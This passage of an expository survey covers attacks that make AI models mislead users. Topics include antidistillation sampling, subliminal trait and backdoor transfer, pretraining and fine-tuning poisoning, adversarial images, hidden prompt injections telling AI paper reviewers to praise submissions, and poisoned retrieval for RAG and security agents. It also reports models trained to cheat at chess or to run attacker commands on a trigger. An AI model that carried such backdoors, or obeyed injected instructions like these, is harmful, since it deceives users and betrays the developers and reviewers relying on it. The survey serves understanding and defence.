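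$$\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \tilde y-y\rVert\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_c \tilde y_c=\arg\max_c y_c$$

The first condition limits how much the probabilities change, and the optional second condition keeps the top answer the same. The company does not know the competitor's student model, so it computes $g_c$ on a model of its own. A competitor can avoid the false probabilities by training only on the top labels, though these contain less information. Honest customers who rely on the confidence scores also receive false ones, which has the same consequences as the calibration attacks described earlier.

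For language models that write out their reasoning, the company can alter the text. The model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word, from a list of probabilities. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change those probabilities to favour tokens that would make a student worse. They use a smaller "proxy" model in place of the unknown student, and compute the direction $g$ in which a small change to its weights $\theta_P$ most quickly raises its loss on a task such as mathematics. For each possible next token $v$, they then compute

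$$\hat\Delta(v)=\frac{\log p(v;\,\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(v;\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. The result is positive if the token is more likely after the proxy has become slightly worse at mathematics. Training a student on such tokens tends to push it in the same harmful direction. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v)+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\Big)$$

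Here $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's original probability, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random its sampling is. A larger $\lambda$ harms students more but also moves the text further from what the teacher would normally write. The company must run the proxy twice for every token, which adds to its costs.

In one mathematics test, the teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly, while training on its reasoning left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random harmed the student as much only when it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the company did not need to guess the student's design.

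Unlike the method for classifiers, antidistillation sampling does not guarantee the same final answer, and it may give paying customers worse explanations. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports cases where the answer stayed correct but the reasoning contained meaningless fragments or switched between languages. A customer who checked the reasoning would be misled or, more likely, would notice something was wrong. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has produced it, which does not change how the teacher reaches its answer.

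A determined competitor may be able to repair the damage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on reasoning altered by antidistillation sampling, combining distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for good answers. The paper concludes that such defences don't last.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

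A teacher model can also change a student model in ways that nobody could guess from the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies containing nothing but numbers and trained a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl, an effect called subliminal learning. Nobody has to design the numbers, whereas Jha and colleagues computed soft labels to pass a backdoor through distillation.

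Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that, in the original finding, the preference passed between models built from the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They found the same pattern in their own test, which used a teacher trained to count letters. Training a student from the same base model on only the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

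Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proposals. One is that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, including numbers. Another is that the effect comes from rare points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Both would help explain why a shared base model matters, because another model would have different accidental links between words and numbers.

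Later tests showed that the effect is easy to lose. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher got its preference from an instruction. Transfer failed altogether for a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect also depends on the student's instructions. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of replies when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but in 12.9% without them. The untrained model named it in 8.9%.

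Nief and colleagues attributed hidden transfer to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights alone and learning a small correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. They found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues corrected this result by choosing a suitable learning rate for each rank, and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a student model with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

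The preference can also transfer without LoRA. Feng and colleagues strengthened the transfer by penalising large weight changes or adding more varied data, and even full training passed on the preference when they used far more data. A developer who limits weight changes to prevent unwanted habits may therefore make the model pick up more of them. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar transfer in models that process both pictures and text.

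Dubiński and colleagues found that number sequences can pass on backdoors as well as harmless traits such as a favourite animal. Their teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its three students, trained on 90,000 number sequences, did so for 23.5% of these prompts on average (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%) and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. In another experiment, the researchers pushed a teacher towards cheating at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without that push.

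These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which many commercial services don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on the French backdoor using only the numbers, but they needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. The success rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. An outsider who publishes text is therefore in a much weaker position than a company that supplies both the model and its probabilities.

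The teacher and student may not need to share a base model when the data is richer than numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used ordinary short answers, with references to the teacher's preference filtered out. The preference still passed from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and none of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped it. Feng and colleagues point to follow-up work that found subtle traces of the preference in these answers, which people and language models could often detect. If so, the transfer is partly ordinary learning from slanted text, which any model could do.

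Most of Draganov and colleagues' datasets came entirely from the biased teacher, and the attack's strength depended on the share of data that was poisoned. Someone who contributes a few answers to a large public collection would therefore have little influence. In distillation, however, a developer may take all the training answers from one teacher. Checking those answers for a hidden preference is hard because, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes, earlier countermeasures require the developer to know which trait to look for.

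## How can a language model be trained to give plausible false answers?

A question such as "Is this drug safe during pregnancy?" can be answered correctly in many different words, so nobody can check a reply against a single label, as they could with a class name. A paragraph may also contain one false sentence among true ones, and readers can't identify it by its style because a language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones.

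Language models still learn from labels. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token at every position. For a document with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, training reduces

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\Theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $p_\Theta$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. That token is the label, so anyone whose web page ends up in the training set has supplied hundreds or thousands of labels. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of questions and replies so that it behaves like an assistant. To poison this stage, an attacker has to write some of the replies or publish a dataset that developers download.

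An attacker can train a model to give a false answer when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, or try to change what the model tells everyone about a whole topic. The second method reaches more people, but the training data usually contain many true statements about the topic that contradict the falsehood. If the attacker uses a rare trigger phrase, the clean data contain almost nothing that contradicts the false answer.

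### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on much more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

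A poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity,

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices between 20 equally likely tokens. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

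Souly and colleagues also taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many fell in the same training batch, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that adding the trigger after a harmful request made it comply instead of refusing. Here too, varying the amount of clean data made little difference.

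None of this would deceive a user, because gibberish and sudden German are obvious, and someone who adds a trigger to get a harmful request answered knows what they are doing. News coverage has obscured this. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), an IT Pro feature, states in its summary line that fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a language model, apparently a loose version of the 250-document result. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part in that study, was more careful. In a blog post quoted in Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, the company said it was unclear whether the trend would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

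Zhang (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in later work, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were pretrained on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then trained on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger was present, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. Success rose with model size, and the attack still worked occasionally when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. The figure of 250 may not hold for other models, because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found, in experiments with gibberish and switches to French, that a model's sensitivity to poison depended on its size and on how far its training had progressed.

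It is also unclear how long such backdoors last. Souly and colleagues continued training the models that switched to German on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* reports that safety training can also weaken backdoors. But Zhang's backdoors survived a full stage of clean fine-tuning, so developers cannot rely on later training to remove them.

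### False medical claims

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University planted convincing falsehoods in training text. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they worked with The Pile, a large public collection of such text, and chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false articles and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. The models trained on this text repeated misinformation on the targeted topics and also gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

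The researchers then reduced the poison to 0.001% of the training data. In one such test, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, one million of the 100 billion training tokens came from 2,000 false articles that cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that at this level more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information. Some of those mistakes may also occur in an untampered model, so the increase is more informative. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, puts the rise in harmful completions at 4.8%. Most answers were therefore unaffected, and a doctor who tried a few questions would probably notice nothing wrong.

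The poisoned models did about as well as untampered ones on five medical benchmarks. Such benchmarks mostly use exam-style questions with fixed options, and a model can pick the right option but still write something false when a patient asks in their own words. The poisoned user ratings described earlier had the opposite effect, changing multiple-choice answers but hardly any open ones. Detecting poisoning therefore requires both kinds of test, with open questions on the topics an attacker might choose.

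Rewording the prompts and further instruction tuning did not repair the models. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) put false medical facts into a model and found that these facts also affected its free-text answers to related questions.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 160 times as many articles as in the gibberish experiment. The estimate assumes that the attacker must keep the poisoned share of the training data constant as the data grows, which Souly and colleagues found unnecessary for a trigger. The assumption is more reasonable for a medical topic, because a larger collection also contains more true articles about it.

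The same team built a program that checks the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a "treats" link from a drug to a disease. The program picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks for the claimed relation between them in the graph, and flags the passage if the graph doesn't support the claim. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the program caught 91.9% of harmful passages in tests, and that 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, says the program runs in near-real time on consumer hardware and works with any model.

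The check doesn't depend on how the falsehood got into the model, so it can also catch unintentional errors. But it is limited by its graph, which may lack a recent discovery or link a drug to a disease without including the right dose. The share of warnings that are correct would also fall in a clinic where harmful statements are rarer than they were in the test.

### Ten examples in a fine-tuning set

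Someone who poisons fine-tuning data has much less clean text to compete with. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model mention a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever it did one task, such as writing a poem from a title. The task itself set off the behaviour, so no trigger phrase was needed.

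In the fixed version of the attack, every poisoned reply contained the same string, for example "Guatemala". In the category version, each poisoned reply could contain any member of a group, such as any country in Central America. The category version worked better when the false answers were years, while the fixed version worked far better when they were people's names. Someone inspecting the dataset could find the fixed string by searching for an oddly frequent word, but might miss a category whose members each appear only once or twice. The fixed strings were also in capital letters, which makes them even easier to spot.

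| Measurement in PoisonForge | Result |
|---|---|
| Average attack success, all models and settings | 38.8% |
| Models above 70% in their most vulnerable setting | 11 of 12 |
| Highest success (Qwen-3-8B, category of years) | 91.5% |
| Average rate of the planted words in other tasks | 0.47% |
| Average change in benchmark accuracy | 1.0 percentage point |

Most rows of the table come from the poem task with replies of about 500 words. Five mentions per poisoned reply roughly doubled the success rate compared with one, and longer replies lowered it, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. Model size had no consistent effect. Sun and colleagues also found that a simple precaution, computing the training loss on the question as well as the reply, made the attack much less successful. Developers usually compute it only on the reply.

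Sun and colleagues chose creative tasks because planted words would stand out in a mathematics answer. Their results show how few examples it takes to steer what a model writes about, but a poem that mentions Guatemala isn't false. The results don't show whether ten examples could make a model assert something it has good evidence against.

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that comes closer to misleading advice. It targets datasets that teach models to reason, in which each example contains a question $q$, a chain of reasoning $c$ and a final answer $r$. The attacker changes only the reasoning in some examples, replacing $(q, c, r)$ with $(q, c^{*}, r)$. This is a clean-label attack on text because the final answers stay correct, and a developer who checks every answer will find no errors.

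The altered reasoning affected subjects that were not in the training data. In one case, a model trained on poisoned examples about organic chemistry later gave biased recommendations about online privacy. Such a model might, for example, recommend the attacker's chosen product when a user asks how to secure a home wireless network. Other versions of the attack distorted a concept or put security flaws into code. Chaudhari and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and report success rates above 70%. An earlier attack that used topics as triggers and kept the replies clean had reached only 5 to 15%.

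Training on the poisoned data also improved scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 10 to 15%, presumably because most of the reasoning was still sound. A developer comparing datasets by benchmark score would have a reason to choose the poisoned one. Filtering out text with unusual perplexity did not work. Having another model rate the reasoning found many altered examples, but only at settings that also removed a substantial share of the clean ones.

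### The hundred-dollar experiment

In July 2026, several news sites reported that a researcher had poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, for less than $100. The poisoning took about an hour, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Digital Trends, 2026). *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, links to the primary source, a set of posts by Paxton-Fear on X.

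According to Antipov, Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned a model to change its coding style, and the model kept the new style even when told to return to the old one. Paxton-Fear then used ten training examples to make the model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's computer. It did so in response to new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas. Because the experiment dealt with insecure code, it provides little evidence about false answers to factual questions. Paxton-Fear also said that larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones, but a few posts are weak evidence for a general rule, and Sun and colleagues saw no clear trend.

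The low cost is believable, though, because others have trained models to misbehave in similar ways. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that inserted potentially malicious code every time someone asked them to edit the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but otherwise behaved normally. Each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train on a single graphics processor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), on Microsoft's security blog, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

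The danger depends on whether anyone installs the altered model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably find such backdoors by examining the weights, but also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The blog flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that fine-tuning produces a new file with a different hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Checking a file's hash against the official release's therefore protects users from someone else's altered copy, but it doesn't help if the original developer trained on poisoned data. Altered copies do circulate. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, an open model that its makers altered to state falsehoods and then shared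 publicly as a demonstration.

### Filtering and later training

Most pretraining experiments put the poison straight into the training set. A real attacker has to get it onto the web and past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for false text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

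$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for someone who automates the posting. The poison had little to do with why the filters discarded most pages, since only 7.2% of pages with genuine comments passed. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the false claims intact. Plausible falsehoods may therefore reach a training set more easily than the gibberish in the 250-document experiment.

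The 0.13% is an estimate because Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites. They used one public set of filters, and some of the sites may block automated posts.

They then tested whether such comments change a model's answers. They pretrained models on short passages that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring that company. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over an untampered model of the same size.

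| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poison: before / after fine-tuning | 0.1% poison: before / after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 / 1.8 | 18.6 / 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 / 3.1 | 20.1 / 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 / 4.2 | 19.6 / 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 / 1.5 | 20.7 / 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 / 2.3 | 19.0 / 2.6 |

When 0.001% of the training text was poisoned, the effect before fine-tuning was nearly four times as large in the largest model as in the smallest. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text, and so on 20 times as much poisoned text. This suggests that the number of poisoned passages matters for opinions on a topic too, although the larger models may have learned more from each passage.

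Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias, especially in the two largest models. Commercial chatbots are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters and go through much more fine-tuning, so this result is reassuring for their users. But Alber and colleagues found that instruction tuning did not repair their medical models, and Zhang's backdoor survived clean training in a model three times as large as Graf and colleagues' biggest. A backdoor may last longer because the clean conversations never contain its trigger, but the medical result is harder to explain. Alber's and Graf's studies differ in subject and in how they measured harm, and neither tested a model as large as those companies now sell.

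On this evidence, the people most at risk are those who fine-tune a model on an unvetted dataset or download an altered copy, because a handful of examples can be enough to teach a model false answers and the model then gets little further training. Poisoning the pretraining of a large commercial model with a specific, believable falsehood looks possible, but no published experiment has done it. According to the clinical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, hostile text in retrieved documents is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for medical tools that look up documents.

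## Can an attacker mislead users without changing the model?

An attacker can mislead users without changing the model by changing its input, such as the picture given to an image classifier, or an essay that a language model is grading or a web page it has looked up. A user can therefore get wrong answers from a model even after checking that its file matches the developer's official release.

### Many small changes to one picture

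In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to make an adversarial example. In their best-known demonstration, a change too faint to see turned a picture that a model labelled "panda" with 58% confidence into one that it labelled "gibbon" with 99% confidence. The method computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x),\, z)\big)$$

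For each number in the picture $x$, the gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss on the correct label $z$ would change if that number rose slightly. The attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moving every number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights to fit the pictures, but this attack leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the picture.

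A linear model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it computes a score $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and answers "truck" if the score is positive. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight, all the changes push the score the same way:

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{3072} |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

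This assumes an average absolute weight of 0.01 and colour values between 0 and 1, so each colour value moves by about 3% of its range. A starting score of 0.4 drops to −0.56. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of "truck" falls from 60% to 36%.

Random noise of the same strength would have little effect. If every weight has size 0.01 and each change has a random sign, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is $\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072}$, about 0.017. The attacker's shift is 55 times as large because all the changes push in the same direction. This gap widens with the number of inputs, so it is larger for more detailed pictures.

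Many neural networks behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed as the reason the fast gradient sign method works on them. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. To compute the gradient, the attacker needs either the model's weights or a substitute model similar enough that the changes also fool the original. The changes can survive printing. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial pictures, including some made with the fast gradient sign method, and photographed them with a phone. The model still mislabelled a large share of the photographs.

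### Any wrong label, or a particular one

The formula above pushes the picture away from its correct label and accepts whatever wrong label results. An attacker who wants a particular label $t$ instead moves the picture so as to reduce the loss on $t$:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x),\, t)\big)$$

Making a model output a particular wrong label is harder than making it output any wrong label. With 1,000 classes, 999 labels would satisfy an attacker who only wants an error, but only one would satisfy an attacker who wants a particular label. However, an attacker who needs a plausible label usually has to choose a particular one.

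When a model gives several labels to one picture, the attacker may also need some of them to stay correct. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, give the example of a spammer whose picture must pass as harmless but still count as scenery, so that a recommendation system shows it to people who like landscapes. They look for the smallest change $r$ for which

$$h_a(x+r) = -y_a \ \text{ for every } a \in A, \qquad h_b(x+r) = y_b \ \text{ for every } b \in B$$

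Here $y$ is 1 for a label that applies to the picture and −1 for one that doesn't, and $h$ is the model's answer. $A$ contains the labels to reverse, and $B$ contains the labels to preserve. Labels often depend on each other, so a change that removes "spam" may also disturb "scenery", and there may be no small change that meets every condition. Song and colleagues' programs therefore keep the altered picture that meets the most conditions. If two are tied, they keep the one with the smaller change.

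### How well current image models resist

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on it at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the value in the calculation above. Another 30 models classify larger photographs from ImageNet, at $\varepsilon = 4/255$. An ordinary image model scores close to zero in this kind of test. The models on the leaderboard do better largely because of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly.

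*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the ImageNet models on 1,000 photographs. Eleven of them labelled between 69.6% and 79.1% of the clean photographs correctly, and between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. The other six withstood a similar attack better, so these are not the best scores available. The eleven models date from 2020 to 2024, and training methods improved noticeably in that time. Two of them have the same design and size, but the 2022 model scored 38.8% under attack and the 2024 model scored 53.1%. The newer model was also more accurate on clean photographs.

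An attacker with full access can still make many hardened models wrong about half the time. That rate counts any wrong label as a success, so an attacker who needs a particular label would succeed less often.

### Hidden text for AI graders

A language model that grades an essay receives the grading instructions and the essay as one sequence of tokens. If the essay contains an instruction to the grader, the model may follow it. This is a form of the indirect prompt injection mentioned in the first section. The attacker doesn't need gradients or knowledge of the model's weights.

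In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that it had found hidden instructions in 17 research papers by authors from 14 institutions. The authors had posted the papers online before peer review, with text in white or very small letters telling AI reviewers to praise the work and leave out its weaknesses. A person looking at the page would see nothing unusual, but a program that extracts the text from the file passes the hidden sentences to the model with the rest.

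One author called the text, which asked for praise, a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to an AI. That explanation is hard to accept, because praise doesn't reveal that a reviewer used an AI. To do that, the text would have to make the model write something recognisable.

In 2024, Ye and colleagues compared AI reviews of the same papers with and without hidden text. The hidden text raised the average score from about 5.3 to about 8 out of 10 and reduced agreement with human reviewers from 53% to 16%. In 2025, Keuper found that simple hidden instructions could raise a model's acceptance rate to 100%. However, many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without them, which leaves an attacker little to gain on a yes-or-no decision. Both studies measured only the effect on the AI review, whereas a conference normally combines several reviews before it decides.

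The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded in July 2025 that hiding text to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct, even if the reviewer broke the rules by using an AI. Its organisers compared this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. For the 2026 conference, they used the same technique to detect AI-written reviews, hiding instructions in submitted papers that made a language model put certain phrases into its review. They rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had agreed to review without AI and then used it.

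Hidden text can also affect training where a language model has replaced human raters, because a rating it raises becomes a wrong training label.

### One false document per question

Assistants that look up documents before answering use a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever converts the question $Q$ and every stored document $T_i$ into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are:

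$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

The language model then reads the $k$ highest-scoring documents and writes an answer. A false document must therefore resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must be convincing enough to outweigh the others.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, tested an attacker who can add one document for each question they want answered wrongly. The attacker knows the questions but not which retriever or language model the victim uses. In each document, the attacker presents the false answer as a correction, conceding that people used to accept the true answer, inventing events that overturned it, and attributing the new answer to several authorities. Another language model then reads the draft, and the attacker's program revises it up to twice if that model doesn't give the false answer. In one example,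 the document claims that newly found studio contracts show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*.

The researchers tried the attack on four small language models, with 100 questions from each of three standard collections. The retriever passed on five documents per question.

| Question collection | Clean passages searched | Poisoned documents | Attack success (%) | Questions that retrieved any poisoned document (%) |
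|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 74–80 | 100 |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 61–63 | 66 |

The second and third columns suggest that the high success rates partly reflect how much of the searchable text was poisoned. For Natural Questions, the attacker wrote nearly half of the documents the system could search. On average, nearly half of the five retrieved documents were poisoned, though some of those concerned other questions. The full Natural Questions collection has 2.7 million documents. The MS-MARCO test is closer to a real system, since only about 1% of its passages were poisoned. There the attack failed mostly because the retriever did not find a poisoned document. Assuming the attack succeeded only when one was retrieved, it worked in more than nine out of ten of those cases.

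The search index contained correct passages throughout, but the models often adopted the false answer anyway. A document's content seems to matter more than its position in the search results. On Natural Questions, this attack's poisoned document ranked first for only 47% of questions, compared with 90% for an older method, PoisonedRAG. Yet PoisonedRAG succeeded at most 46% of the time when it was also limited to adding one document per question.

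ToxicRAG's lead over its closest rivals is less certain. It did better by 0 to 11 percentage points, but its own results varied by more than that. With the same language model, retriever and settings, Lu and colleagues report a success rate on Natural Questions of 88% in the main experiment and 71% in a later one. They did not fully fix which questions were sampled, which may explain the difference. The same language model wrote the poisoned documents and judged whether the attacks succeeded.

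### When no other source exists

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) examines what happens when the assistant has few other sources of information. The researchers tested security agents, which are language models that look for weaknesses in software, run commands and consult reports by specialists. Each poisoned report described a real weakness but included a false claim, for example that a built-in protection makes the weakness harmless. A company that relied on such an agent could wrongly conclude that its server was safe. Each poisoned report took the researchers 30 to 60 minutes to write.

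In the first experiment, Park and colleagues gave agents a poisoned report directly, with no competing report. The practice challenges came mostly from a Korean site, so little had been published about them in English. The false claim changed the agent's plan in all 23 combinations of model and challenge, across models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The next test used 11 real weaknesses and a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model rejected the false claims about the three famous ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java component. The other eight had become public after its training data ended, and it accepted the false claims about seven of them. These claims concerned how software behaves while running, which the agent could not see in the description. The eighth weakness was a flaw in the Redis database. An older model had accepted the false claim about it, but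 Opus 4.6 had enough background knowledge of Redis to reject it.

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by the evidence available to the agent. Agents reject a claim that the code contradicts. If the code doesn't settle the matter, the result depends on what the model learned in training, and if that doesn't help either, the agent accepts the claim. The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is partly circular, because Park and colleagues sorted the real weaknesses into these three categories partly by which claims the model had accepted.

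The agents could have checked the exact software version or tested whether the supposed protection existed, but none did. In one challenge, an agent accepted a false claim when the researchers handed it the report, but rejected the same claim when it worked through the whole task and found contradicting code.

Tests on live search tools are consistent with this. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, while posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, so nothing contradicted the posts. Well-known falsehoods are less effective. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran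 and Russia when the broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard asked about them. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse.

### The president who had not died of rabies

In June 2026, Search Assist, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, displayed false claims that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vice President JD Vance had also died of it. In a report for Gizmodo, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) traces the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit community whose members make up stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them.

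Besides the Reddit posts, Search Assist cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) points out that the WKNA49 article was itself based on the Reddit posts. The false claim therefore appeared to have two independent sources when both came from the same invented story.

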